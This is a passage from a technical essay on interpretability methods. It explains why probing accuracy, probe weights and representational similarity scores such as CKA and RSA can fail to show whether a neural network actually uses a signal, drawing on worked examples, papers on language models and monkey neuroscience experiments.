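Here H(*T*) is the entropy of the labels, the average number of bits needed to record one, and H(*T* | *R*) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the activation. Nobody can calculate this second term directly, but the average loss of a probe, −log₂ *q*(*T* | *R*), can never be lower in expectation. This gives a lower bound:

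I(*T*; *R*) ≥ H(*T*) − average loss of the probe

A more accurate model of the labels makes the bound tighter. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advise using the best-performing probe available, however complex, which is the opposite of what Hewitt and Liang's results seem to support.

Taken to its limit, this approach removes most of the reason for probing. The network computes *R* from the input *S* alone, so anyone who has the input can run the network up to that layer and apply any probe they like. The input must therefore tell them at least as much about the label as the activation does:

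I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; *R*)

By the data-processing inequality, a network's activations can't hold more information about a label than the input *S* they are computed from. In a language model, *S* has to be the whole sentence, because a word's activation depends on the words around it. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the sentence can in principle be worked out from them, so the complete set of activations holds exactly as much information as the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would measure only how far sentences determine their labels, which is a fact about language and not about the network.

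An imperfect probe measures how much information about a label it can read from a representation, which may be less than the representation holds. Suppose an input consists of two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the label records whether they differ. The input determines the label, so it holds 1 bit of information about it. The best logistic probe, which is a linear readout with a probability as its output, can do no better than assign a probability of one half to every input, so its lower bound on that information is 0 bits. If a hidden unit computes |*x*₁ − *x*₂|, a linear readout of that unit is always right. The unit adds no information about the label but makes it linearly readable. A rise in probing accuracy from one layer to the next must likewise be explained by the label becoming easier for the probe to read.

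Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far probing estimates can differ from the information actually present. They compared BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector everywhere. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the one that performed best on validation data. In English, part-of-speech tags had an entropy of 3.61 bits. Probing BERT reduced this uncertainty to 0.23 bits, and probing fastText reduced it to 0.39. In Turkish, BERT left more uncertainty than fastText, 0.36 bits against 0.23. BERT left less uncertainty than fastText in only five of eleven languages.

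If BERT's vectors are all distinct, each one determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, so BERT cannot contain less information about the tags than fastText does. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the results where BERT appeared to contain less to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. Even with their powerful probes, the results therefore depended on how easily a probe could learn to extract the tags.

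### Simpler probes and description length

If the goal is to measure how easily information can be extracted, it makes sense to restrict the probe, because the restriction defines what counts as easy. A linear probe tests whether one weighted sum per label is enough. If it fails, a more complex probe might still work. When Hewitt and Liang tried to predict each word's grammatical parent in the sentence, a simple bilinear probe, which multiplies pairs of activations through a weight matrix, reached 89.0 per cent accuracy, and a probe with a hidden layer reached 92.3 per cent. The hidden-layer probe also scored 93.0 per cent on the control task, so its extra accuracy could come from information that the simpler probe cannot extract, from memorising, or from both.

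Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) puts a price on complexity instead of fixing it in advance. Imagine a sender who knows the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender can transmit a probe, followed by whatever the receiver needs to correct its predictions. In the simplest textbook form, the total cost is

description length = bits to specify the probe + Σᵢ −log₂ *q*(*z*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ)

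If the labels follow a simple pattern in the activations, a probe that takes few bits to describe leaves few errors to correct. If the labels are random, an accurate probe has to contain a large table of words and their labels, so the description length is high even though the accuracy is also high. Voita and Titov report that description length gives more stable and informative results than standard probes.

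Simpler probes, control tasks and description length all strengthen the claim that a layer encodes a property. They cannot show that the network uses the property, because none of them takes the network's later weights into account. Unit 2 of the brightness network would pass all these tests, even though it has no effect on the output. A linear probe needs only one weight to read brightness from it, so the description is short, and the probe would do badly on random labels assigned to brightness levels.

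Belinkov calls this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of probing. The studies in Belinkov's review disagree about whether a model is more likely to use a property that is easier to extract. In one study, when a property's description length indicated that it was easy to extract, models were more likely to make predictions consistent with it. Another found that the features with high probing scores differed from those that mattered when researchers trained the network further on the same property. Others used amnesic probing, which removes a property from the activations and measures the effect on behaviour, and found that high probing accuracy did not guarantee a large effect.

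### Properties the training task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether a network encodes a property only if its task requires it. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network on the 69,652 sentence pairs, out of 392,702 in a standard dataset, in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a network do the task. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on an equally large sample of the full dataset. They then froze both networks and probed each for the tense of new sentences.

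The procedure was repeated for two other properties, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural and whether its direct object is. The words that signal each property in the probe's training sentences did not appear in its test sentences, so the probe could not score well by memorising words. The table gives the results for a recurrent network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its internal states. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50 per cent.

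| Property | Starting word vectors | Probing accuracy, property varied in training (%) | Probing accuracy, property held constant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pre-trained | 82.93 | 82.79 |
| Subject number | Pre-trained | 79.53 | 78.81 |
| Object number | Pre-trained | 76.11 | 75.48 |
| Tense | Random | 63.75 | 63.07 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.50 | 69.12 |
| Object number | Random | 63.89 | 63.77 |

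Holding a property constant changed the probing accuracy by less than one percentage point in every row of the table. The starting word vectors had a much larger effect. The networks in the upper half of the table began with vectors pretrained on other text, which already reflected a good deal of grammar. With random starting vectors, the accuracy for tense fell by almost 20 points. Much of the information the probe found in the networks with pretrained vectors therefore came from those vectors.

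Probes remained somewhat more accurate than chance even with random starting vectors, and an artificial task helps to explain why. Ravichander and colleagues generated pairs of strings made of the letters *a* and *b*, and trained networks to decide whether both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random later position in half of the strings, regardless of the right answer. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. Smaller networks retained less information about the *c* but were just as accurate on the task, so spare capacity is probably part of the reason.

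In the sentence experiment, the automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the standard labels only 89.37 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense set. The artificial task avoids this problem because the researchers controlled every letter. The experiments show that probing accuracy can be the same whether or not the property is useful for the training task, but they don't show that a network trained on mixed tenses ignores tense.

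Similarly, in a study of human vision that Hu and colleagues cite, researchers could use activity across much of the visual system to decode the category of an object a person saw, but only some of those activity patterns predicted how people categorised the object.

### Why a probe's weights do not locate the information

The units with the largest weights in a successful probe do not necessarily hold the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2019 method that uses a probe's weights to identify the neurons for a concept. Neuroscientists had made similar inferences about brain regions. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) uses an example with two channels to show how such inferences can fail.

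Channel 1 records a signal *s* plus noise *d*, and channel 2 records the noise alone:

*x*₁ = *s* + *d*, *x*₂ = *d*

Suppose channel 1 records *s* + *d* and channel 2 records only *d*, where *d* is noise, such as the heartbeat in a brain recording. The signal *s* is +1 for one class of input and −1 for the other, equally often, and *d* is independent of *s* with a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of only about 0.45 with the class. Subtracting channel 2 from it gives *s* exactly, so the best weights are *w* = (1, −1). Channel 2 gets as large a weight as channel 1 because it cancels the noise, even though it contains nothing about the class.

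The general result follows from least squares. Centre the activations *x*, code the two equally common classes as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and choose the weights *w* that minimise the average of (*w*ᵀ*x* − *y*)². Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ*w* = Cov(*x*, *y*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the units. Cov(*x*, *y*) is half of Δμ, the difference between the average activations of the two classes. If Σ has an inverse, then

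*w* = ½ Σ⁻¹Δμ

The class averages differ along the direction Δμ. The factor Σ⁻¹ tilts the probe away from this direction to suppress variation that would blur the classes. The two directions coincide only if multiplying Δμ by Σ leaves its direction unchanged, as happens when the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances.

In the example, the variance of channel 1 is 1 + 4 = 5, that of channel 2 is 4 and their covariance is also 4. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so Δμ = (2, 0). The calculation is

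Σ = [5, 4; 4, 4], Σ⁻¹ = [1, −1; −1, 1.25], *w* = ½ Σ⁻¹(2, 0) = (1, −1)

with a semicolon separating the rows of each matrix. Multiplying the weights by Σ reverses the tilt: Σ*w* = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1 alone. Haufe and colleagues call the result an activation pattern. For any linear probe with a single output, it is

*a* = Σ*w* / Var(*w*ᵀ*x*)

Each entry of the pattern *a* is the covariance between one unit's activity and the probe's output, divided by the variance of that output. This is provably the only pattern for which the leftover activity, *x* − *a*(*w*ᵀ*x*), is uncorrelated with the output. For a least-squares probe, the pattern points along Δμ, the difference between the class averages, so a researcher who wants to know where the classes differ could compute that difference without training a probe.

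Haufe and colleagues also simulated recordings from 64 channels containing a signal, a stronger distractor and random noise. Over 100 datasets, their classifiers' weights correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44 to 0.76, while the activation patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. Forcing most weights towards zero, a common way to make a probe easier to interpret, gave a correlation of only 0.65. However, the correction depends on the probe, because a probe that extracts a mixture of signal and noise yields a pattern for that mixture.

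The same algebra applies to language models, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show. A layer there often has thousands of units and the researcher has fewer labelled examples, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker add a multiple λ of the identity matrix before inverting it:

*w*(λ) ∝ (Σ_W + λ*I*)⁻¹Δμ

A linear probe for two classes can use the direction (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ, where Δμ is the difference between the class means, Σ_W is the average covariance within the classes, and λ is the regularization strength. When Σ_W is invertible, a λ near zero gives nearly the same direction as the least-squares probe, and a very large λ gives nearly the direction of Δμ. For truthfulness and sentiment, the direction that made the best probe differed from the one that steered the model best.

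Haufe and colleagues motivate their correction with the example of a surgeon who must decide where to cut without damaging a brain function. A surgeon who relied on the weights might spare tissue that carries only noise and remove tissue that carries the signal. The activation pattern shows more reliably where the signal is present, but a region can carry a signal that the function does not depend on.

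## How a subspace can track behaviour without driving it

A signal that a network does not use can be more accurate than the one it uses. A probe then ranks the unused signal above the used one. This can happen in a network with only two units.

### An accurate unit with no effect

A task variable *z* is +1 for half of the inputs and −1 for the other half. Unit 1 holds *z* plus normally distributed noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Unit 2 holds *z* exactly. The network outputs the sign of unit 1:

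*u*₁ = *z* + noise, *u*₂ = *z*, output = sign(*u*₁)

A probe on unit 2 always recovers *z*. The best probe on unit 1 predicts *z* from the unit's sign, which is wrong for the 15.9 per cent of inputs where the noise flips the sign, so the probe is 84.1 per cent accurate. The output is also the sign of unit 1, so it matches *z*, and therefore unit 2, on 84.1 per cent of inputs. When two variables are each +1 and −1 equally often, their correlation is the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. The correlation between the output and unit 2 is therefore 0.841 − 0.159, or about 0.68.

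| Measurement | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best probe for *z* | 84% | 100% |
| Correlation with the output | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Outputs that change when we reverse the unit's sign | 100% | 0% |

Setting unit 2 to zero, or to any other value, also leaves the output unchanged, because *u*₂ does not appear in the formula for the output. A researcher who compared probing accuracies to find the unit that drives the network's decision would pick the wrong one.

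Predicting the output from both units with a linear regression, without an intervention, does not reveal that unit 2 has no effect on the output. The regression gives unit 1 a weight of 0.48 and unit 2 a weight of 0.20. Unit 2 gets a weight because the output jumps from −1 to +1 as unit 1 crosses zero, and a straight line fits that jump badly, so including unit 2 reduces the error. Holding *z* fixed is a better check. Among inputs with *z* = +1, unit 2 never varies, so it cannot predict which of them the network gets wrong, whereas unit 1 predicts every error. But this check also fails if unit 2 copies unit 1 along with its noise, just as no correlation could separate the two units of the brightness network.

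Unit 2 is epiphenomenal, meaning it correlates with the behaviour but has no effect on it. A subspace has no effect on a behaviour, or is inert for it, over a set of inputs if replacing the subspace's activity on any of those inputs with its activity on any other, while the rest of the activation stays fixed, leaves the behaviour unchanged. An inert subspace need not correlate with anything.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a formal version of this condition. Let ψ stand for everything the network computes from a given layer onwards, and let *X* be a set of activations at that layer. The behavioural null space contains every change *v* that makes no difference to any of them:

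*N*(ψ, *X*) = {*v* : ψ(*x* + *v*) = ψ(*x*) for every *x* in *X*}

In the two-unit network, the behavioural null space contains every change to unit 2 alone. Despite the name, it need not be a subspace. If every recorded value of unit 1 is at least 0.1 from zero, then raising unit 1 by 0.05 never changes an output, so that change belongs to the null space, but raising it by 5 does change outputs. Seeing no effect from a small change along a direction therefore doesn't show that the direction is inert. The change has to be as large as the differences between real inputs.

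### Why a signal may not reach the output

The simplest reason is that the signal lies in the null space of the next weight matrix, as unit 2 does. A matrix that maps a layer to a smaller one always has a nonzero null space. For instance, an image classifier with 1,024 hidden units and ten outputs discards at least 1,014 dimensions of its hidden layer at the last step, but a probe can still read all of them.

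The last matrix of a language model, called the unembedding, usually expands the activation. In GPT-2, it turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores (logits), one for each token that could come next. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that this matrix's singular values drop almost to zero at around the 755th, which leaves about a dozen directions with hardly any direct effect on the logits, even though a matrix of this shape could in principle pass on every direction. Certain neurons, which the paper calls entropy neurons, write almost exclusively to those directions.

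Even so, these neurons affect the output, because a normalisation step called LayerNorm comes before the unembedding and divides the activation by its size. Suppose an activation is (3, 0) and the unembedding uses only the first number. Dividing by the length, 3, gives 1. If a neuron adds 4 to the second number, the activation becomes (3, 4), and dividing by the new length, 5, reduces the first number to 0.6. All the logits shrink in the same proportion, so the model is less confident but the most likely token stays the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examines versions of GPT-2 without the normalisation. The same neurons still write to almost the same null space there, but they can no longer affect the logits in this way.

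An approximate null space calls for even more caution, because weak amplification by the unembedding is poor evidence that a direction is inert. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) sorts the directions of a model's final activation into twenty bands by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them, and finds that the most weakly amplified directions matter disproportionately for prediction.

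A signal can also get through to the next layer and cancel out later. Give the two-unit network another layer with units *p* and *q*:

*p* = *u*₁ + *u*₂, *q* = *u*₂, output = sign(*p* − *q*)

The output is still the sign of *u*₁. The next layer reads unit 2 twice, and the subtraction removes it. In terms of weight matrices, *W*₁*v* is nonzero for a change *v* to unit 2, but *W*₂*W*₁*v* is zero. Inspecting only the next layer's weights would suggest that the network uses unit 2.

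Nonlinear functions can also block a signal. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs zero whenever its total input is negative, so changes that keep the total below zero have no effect on its output. In a small network that Grant and colleagues construct, one ReLU receives *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄ from the layer before. For the four natural activations, this total is 0, 0, −1 and −2, so the unit outputs zero for all of them. The pathway is dormant, but an intervention that pushes the total above zero would activate it. A nonlinearity can also block some of the variation in a direction that the network uses. The output of the two-unit network depends on the sign of unit 1, so moving unit 1 from 0.5 to 3 has no effect, but moving it from 0.5 to −0.5 does.

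In a transformer, a signal may also sit at a token position from which it can no longer affect the output being studied. Attention layers copy information between positions, and no copying happens after the last of them. The final layer's activations at the third word of a sentence can therefore influence the prediction of the fourth word, but not of the tenth. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* reports that, in its object-counting networks, probes accurately recovered the count from the final layer's activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations no longer affected the answer.

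### Inert signals and backups

Deleting a signal can also leave behaviour unchanged when the network uses that signal but has another copy of it. Suppose unit 3 is an exact copy of unit 1 and the output is the sign of their sum. Setting either unit to zero doesn't change the sign, so someone who deletes one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Setting both to zero makes the sum zero for every input, so the output no longer depends on the signal.

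Overwriting works better than deletion here. If we replace unit 3's value with its value from an input that gives the opposite output, the two units push the output in opposite directions, and the larger one determines it. For randomly chosen pairs of inputs with opposite outputs, this flips the output half the time. Applying the same procedure to unit 2 would never flip the output.

A backup unit may also affect the output only when the main unit is inactive. Suppose unit 1 produces every output in normal operation, and the network uses unit 3 only when unit 1 is inactive. Deleting unit 1 then changes nothing, because unit 3 replaces it. Giving unit 1 a conflicting value would reveal its role, because unit 1 would still be active and the network would not use unit 3.

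Brains can be organised in a similar way. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on a part of the mouse cortex that prepares movements. Activity on both sides of the brain predicted the coming movement. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait before the movement. Either side could maintain the plan and restore the other, so an experimenter who silenced only one would underestimate how much the animal depended on the signal.

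### Inert for one behaviour, at one place, on some inputs

A claim that a subspace is inert is incomplete unless it specifies, among other things, which behaviour the subspace doesn't affect. In the simplified example above, the entropy neurons don't change which token GPT-2 ranks first, but they do change how much probability that token gets. An experimenter who records only the top token would miss this effect.

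The location of a deletion matters too. Deleting unit 2 changes *p* and *q* by the same amount and leaves the output unchanged. Deleting *q*, which holds the same number one layer later, changes the output to the sign of *u*₁ + *u*₂, because *q* no longer cancels the *u*₂ in *p*. This changes about 14 per cent of outputs and raises the network's accuracy at identifying *z* from 84.1 to 97.7 per cent. Grant and colleagues make the general point that a change at one layer may leave the final output the same but still alter the computations in the layers after it.

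The blocked ReLU is inert on four activations but might not be on a fifth. If changing a subspace changes the behaviour on even one input, the subspace is not inert, but no number of tests without a change can prove that it is inert on untested inputs. The weights can sometimes prove this, for example when all of a unit's outgoing weights are exactly zero.

### Many hidden layers for one function

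Unit 2 is inert because we designed it to be. How much inert activity ordinary networks can have is a mathematical question, and *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) answers it completely for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear functions. The first weight matrix turns an input *x* into hidden activations *W*₁*x*, and the second turns those into the output *W*₂*W*₁*x*. The error is the average squared difference between outputs and targets.

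The error depends only on the product of the two matrices. Provided that the hidden layer is not too narrow, a pair of matrices reaches the lowest possible error exactly when

*W*₂*W*₁Σₓₓ = Σᵧₓ

where Σₓₓ holds the average products of the input variables with one another and Σᵧₓ the average products of the targets with the inputs. Many pairs satisfy this equation. If the target is six times the input and there is one hidden unit, the weights can be 2 and 3, or 600 and 0.01. In a wider layer, the first matrix can remix the hidden units in any reversible way as long as the second matrix undoes the remixing.

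The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need. Let the input consist of two independent quantities, *a* and *b*, each with a variance of 1, and let the target be *a*. Here are two networks with zero error:

| | Hidden units | Output weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean network | *a* and 0 | 1 and 0 | *a* |
| Cluttered network | *a* + *b* and *b* | 1 and −1 | *a* |

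A linear probe recovers *b* perfectly from the cluttered network, but the network's output does not depend on *b*. A change in *b* moves both hidden units by the same amount, and the output weights cancel the two changes.

Braun and colleagues derive a formula that covers every solution with the lowest error. They divide the input directions into those the task needs, those that vary in the data without being needed, and those that never vary in the data. On the training inputs, the hidden activations always have the form

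*H* = *Q* · (relevant part of the inputs) + Γ · (irrelevant part of the inputs)

*Q* can be any matrix that loses none of the relevant information. Γ is restricted only where irrelevant information overlaps with relevant information. There, the hidden layer must also carry enough of the irrelevant information elsewhere for the output weights to subtract it, as *b* alone did in the cluttered network.

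They then narrow this family by asking for something besides low error, which gives four kinds of solution.

| Solution | What it minimises besides the error | Hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Task-agnostic |
| Least-squares | The size of the overall map, *W*₂*W*₁ | Task-agnostic |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activity plus that of the output weights | Task-specific |
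| Minimum weight-norm | The size of both weight matrices | Task-specific |

The terms in the last column refer to the table of similarities between inputs, the kind that RSA compares. In a task-specific solution, the training data determine that table completely, and the hidden layer can vary only by rotation and reflection. In a task-agnostic solution, the table depends on which of many possible sets of weights the network happens to have.

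To show how little the task constrains hidden activations in the task-agnostic case, Braun and colleagues trained networks to place 16 items, such as a pea, in a hierarchy of categories like "alive" and "plant". They found a lowest-error solution whose hidden activations form a picture of an elephant when laid out as a grid of units by items. The similarities between items in this network have a clear structure unrelated to the hierarchy, so behaviour does not fix the geometry of a hidden layer. The picture need not involve any inert directions, because remixing the task-relevant information can be enough to produce it, and the output may then depend on all of it.

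### What this freedom does to alignment scores

Braun and colleagues also ran simulations of two standard methods for comparing hidden layers. They moved networks at random among solutions to a small regression task with four training examples and two outputs, and compared the hidden layers along the way. Some comparisons were between networks that computed the same function, and others were between networks that computed different functions.

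The first comparison used linear predictivity, the share of variance in one layer that a linear regression on another can explain. Neuroscientists often use it to score how well a model matches a brain area. Pairs of networks with the same function scored slightly higher on average, but the kind of solution mattered far more. Task-agnostic layers predicted other layers well, even in networks with a different function. Scores were lowest when predicting a task-agnostic layer from a task-specific one, even when both networks computed the same function.

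If a layer retains everything that varies in the input, weighted sums of its units can reproduce any layer that another linear network computes from the same input. The cluttered network therefore predicts the lean one perfectly, and it would predict a network that outputs *b* just as well. The lean network cannot predict the cluttered one because it has discarded *b*. High predictivity may mean only that the predicting layer has discarded little information about the input.

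RSA scores that involved a task-agnostic layer rose and fell unpredictably as the networks' weights changed, although each network kept computing the same function. Scores between task-specific layers stayed constant. But the two task-specific kinds, minimum weight-norm and minimum representation-norm networks, have different similarity tables, so they did not match each other perfectly even when they computed the same function. On this evidence, RSA tracks function only if something has already forced the networks into the same kind of solution.

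A linear decoder trained on the hidden layer at the start of a walk soon failed, although the network's output stayed correct. The decoder failed because it stayed fixed while the network's output weights changed along with the hidden layer. Neuroscientists have observed such drift in several brain regions of animals whose behaviour remains stable.

No complete formula of this kind is available for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used known ways to alter a network without changing its function. They trained a classifier with 1,024 ReLUs on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One alteration adds neurons with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. These neurons respond to the images, and their activity counts toward alignment scores, but like unit 2 they cannot influence the output. Other alterations duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both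 copies, or scale a neuron's activity up and its outgoing weights down. Such alterations were enough to make the similarity table task-agnostic. The researchers also ran a looser test that preserved the predicted digit for every training image but not the exact outputs. In that test, they reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants.

### Whether training removes unused activity

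Training may not find such solutions, even though they exist. A sceptic could argue that training tends to remove inert activity because it serves no purpose, so whatever a probe finds in a trained network is probably in use. Braun and colleagues test this argument by asking which pressures would favour task-specific solutions.

Noise in the inputs does not. If its variance is σ², it raises the expected error of a linear network by

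½σ²‖*W*₂*W*₁‖²

which depends only on the overall map. The lean and cluttered networks have the same overall map, so input noise harms them equally. The need to generalise does not favour the lean network either, because the error on new data also depends only on the product of the matrices.

Noise in the weights is different. An error in an output weight gets multiplied by the hidden activity, and an error in a first-layer weight passes through the output weights. With suitably scaled noise, the expected error grows in proportion to

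‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²

plus a constant. In the lean network, the average squared hidden activity is 1 and the squared output weights also sum to 1. The figures for the cluttered network are 3 and 2, so it suffers more. Braun and colleagues prove that only the minimum representation-norm solutions, which are task-specific, minimise the expected error under this kind of noise. The same reasoning applies to a neuron whose outgoing weights are zero: noise makes those weights slightly positive or negative, and the neuron's activity leaks into the output.

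Their experiments with eight trained networks on MNIST supported this. Noise in the weights harmed the networks with added, duplicated or rescaled neurons faster than it harmed the originals, though it harmed those with duplicated neurons less than the other altered networks because the duplicates' errors partly averaged out. Input noise harmed only the networks whose input weights had been altered for directions that the training images never used. With almost no noise, none of the alterations raised the error on test images.

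In *Ghosts in Neural Networks*, Sonoda, Ishikawa and Ikeda (2026) reach a related result about weights instead of activations. They study infinitely wide two-layer networks, in which two parameter settings compute the same function exactly when their difference lies in a particular null space. They also work out how disturbing the parameters can make information in that null space visible in the output.

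The sceptic's argument therefore has some merit. Ordinary training adds no noise to the weights, but penalties on large weights also discourage inert activity, and Braun and colleagues got task-specific layers on MNIST by starting from small weights. However, the formula's term for inert activity grows with the square of that activity, so a signal at a hundredth of the usual scale adds only a ten-thousandth as much, and a probe can still read it by multiplying it by a hundred. There is also no pressure to remove a signal that helps with any part of the training task. A language model needs verb tense to write grammatical sentences, and it may keep tense in its activations while doing arithmetic, where tense is useless. Someone who studies a single behaviour of a large model should expect to find much activity that is inert for that behaviour, even if training has removed everything that is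 inert for every behaviour.

### Two precedents from monkeys

Neuroscientists found activity of this kind in motor cortex, which drives movement but becomes active well before a movement starts. In *Cortical activity in the null space*, Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2014) asked why a monkey can hold still while preparing to move. They treated muscle activity as a readout of many neurons and found that changes in the neurons' activity during preparation cancelled out in that readout. They call patterns that cancel out output-null, and patterns that reach the muscles output-potent. The same mechanism largely explained why preparatory activity in the neighbouring dorsal premotor cortex reached motor cortex only weakly.

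Output-null activity does not directly drive the muscles at that moment, but it is essential to the overall computation, according to the review *Preparatory activity and the expansive null-space* (2024). The output-null account may not hold everywhere. In *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement*, Darlington and Lisberger (2020) found that preparatory firing in an area that controls smooth eye movements predicted the coming movement. They propose that this area sets how strongly the eyes respond to what the animal sees, so its activity can rise without moving the eyes.

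Researchers can't look up a brain's output weights as they can an artificial network's. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making*, for example, defines movement dimensions as those that best match activity in the nuclei that drive licking. Its null dimensions are those at right angles to the movement dimensions, so the label "null" also rests on a correlation.

Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, measured correlation and causal effect in the same animals. Two monkeys watched a moving pattern and reported its direction by looking at one of two targets. The researchers recorded from the middle temporal area (MT), which responds to motion, and the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), where activity builds up as a decision forms. They measured choice probability, which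 is how well a neuron's firing predicts the choice apart from the effect of the stimulus (0.5 is chance). This is the check with *z* held fixed. They then silenced each area with a drug.

| Area | Mean choice probability | Loss of sensitivity to motion after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| MT | 0.54 | 68.5% |
| LIP | 0.70 | 3.7%, not statistically significant |

LIP predicted the monkeys' choices better than the other area did, yet they could apparently do the task without it. A separate task showed that the drug had worked. When the monkeys could freely choose either target, silencing LIP made them choose the one on the affected side less often. Katz and colleagues suggest that the decision signals in LIP may be feedback from elsewhere. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* also warns that choice probabilities can come from signals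 sent back from later stages. LIP would then resemble a copy of the deciding unit that nothing reads.

A later experiment suggests instead that other parts of the brain took over from the silenced neurons. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue and followed the effect from trial to trial. All four monkeys at first chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared after 500, although the silenced neurons stayed silent. In the three monkeys that received the same drug, the bias also weakened from one session to the next.

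LIP therefore does influence these choices, and the null result of Katz and colleagues probably reflects compensation, at least in part. It is less clear that this influence comes from LIP's decision signal. Jeurissen and colleagues found that silencing the area mainly biased monkeys against one side and did not consistently reduce their sensitivity to the evidence. Silencing also removes every signal the area carries, not just the decision signal. An artificial network with frozen weights cannot relearn over hundreds of trials as a monkey can, but Hu and colleagues note that its later components can partly compensate for a deleted one within a single run.

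## Tests of whether alignment scores follow function

Braun and colleagues proved that linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden activity. For the nonlinear networks used in practice, researchers have had to test experimentally how closely alignment scores follow function. Ding and colleagues set the pattern for these tests in 2021, arguing that a score should change when an alteration to the activations affects function (sensitivity) and stay much the same when it does not (specificity).

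Studies of this kind differ in what they count as function. Some train a new readout on the activations and measure its performance, which tests decodability. Others measure the network's own outputs. Alignment scores have mostly followed readout performance more closely than the network's outputs.

### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues first compared copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed. Such copies make similar predictions, so their corresponding layers should be similar under a specific score. Under PWCCA, however, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer within one copy. Under CKA, a seventh layer was closer to its counterpart in the other copy than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network.

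To test sensitivity, they removed principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with those of lowest variance, and trained a linear probe to recognise the sentiment of film reviews from what remained. The probe was 80 per cent accurate on the intact layer, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The table shows how much they had to remove before the difference measured by each score exceeded the difference between two random seeds.

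| Score | Components removed by then (%) | Probe accuracy by then (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55 | 75 |
| Procrustes distance | 85 | 70 |
| CKA | 97 | 63 |

By CKA, the trimmed layer still resembled the original more than a retrained copy did until the probe had lost 17 percentage points of accuracy. Klabunde and colleagues' survey describes this as a fall of over 15 per cent in the model's accuracy, but the figure is for the probe, and the experiment did not measure changes in BERT's own predictions. CKA missed the loss because it gives almost no weight to low-variance components, regardless of how much a probe can read from them.

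Ding and colleagues then replaced these pass-or-fail tests with a correlation. From a set of layers or networks, they take the one that performs best on some task as the reference. For each of the others, they record its distance from the reference and the gap in performance, then compute the rank correlation between the two. A value of 1 means ranking the layers or networks by distance gives the same order as ranking them by performance gap.

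| What varied | Measure of function | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Probe for sentiment | 0.890 | 0.905 | 0.829 |
| Seed and share of components removed | Probe for sentiment | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.870 |
| Seed for further training on sentence pairs | Network's accuracy on misleading pairs | 0.551 | 0.462 | 0.568 |
| Seeds for both stages of training | Network's accuracy on pairs with antonyms | 0.243 | 0.227 | 0.204 |
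| Seeds for both stages of training | Network's accuracy on pairs with numbers | 0.071 | 0.122 | 0.031 |

The scores succeeded in the third row. Those networks did about equally well on ordinary sentence pairs, but their accuracy on pairs that share words without one implying the other ranged from 0 to nearly 60 per cent. The scores partly predicted these differences from activations on ordinary pairs alone. They predicted little in the last two rows, and did no better for 100 image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs (0.060 for Procrustes distance and 0.041 for CKA). Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied less in these sets, so the lower results further down the table may not be due only to the switch from probes to the networks' own answers.

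### Changing CKA while the outputs stay the same

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, looked for changes that CKA ought to ignore. Take a centred activation matrix, copy it, and shift the activations of some of the inputs by a distance *c* in one direction. They prove that as *c* grows, the linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches

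[ρ / (1 − ρ)] · (‖*m*‖² / average of ‖*x*‖²) · √*D*

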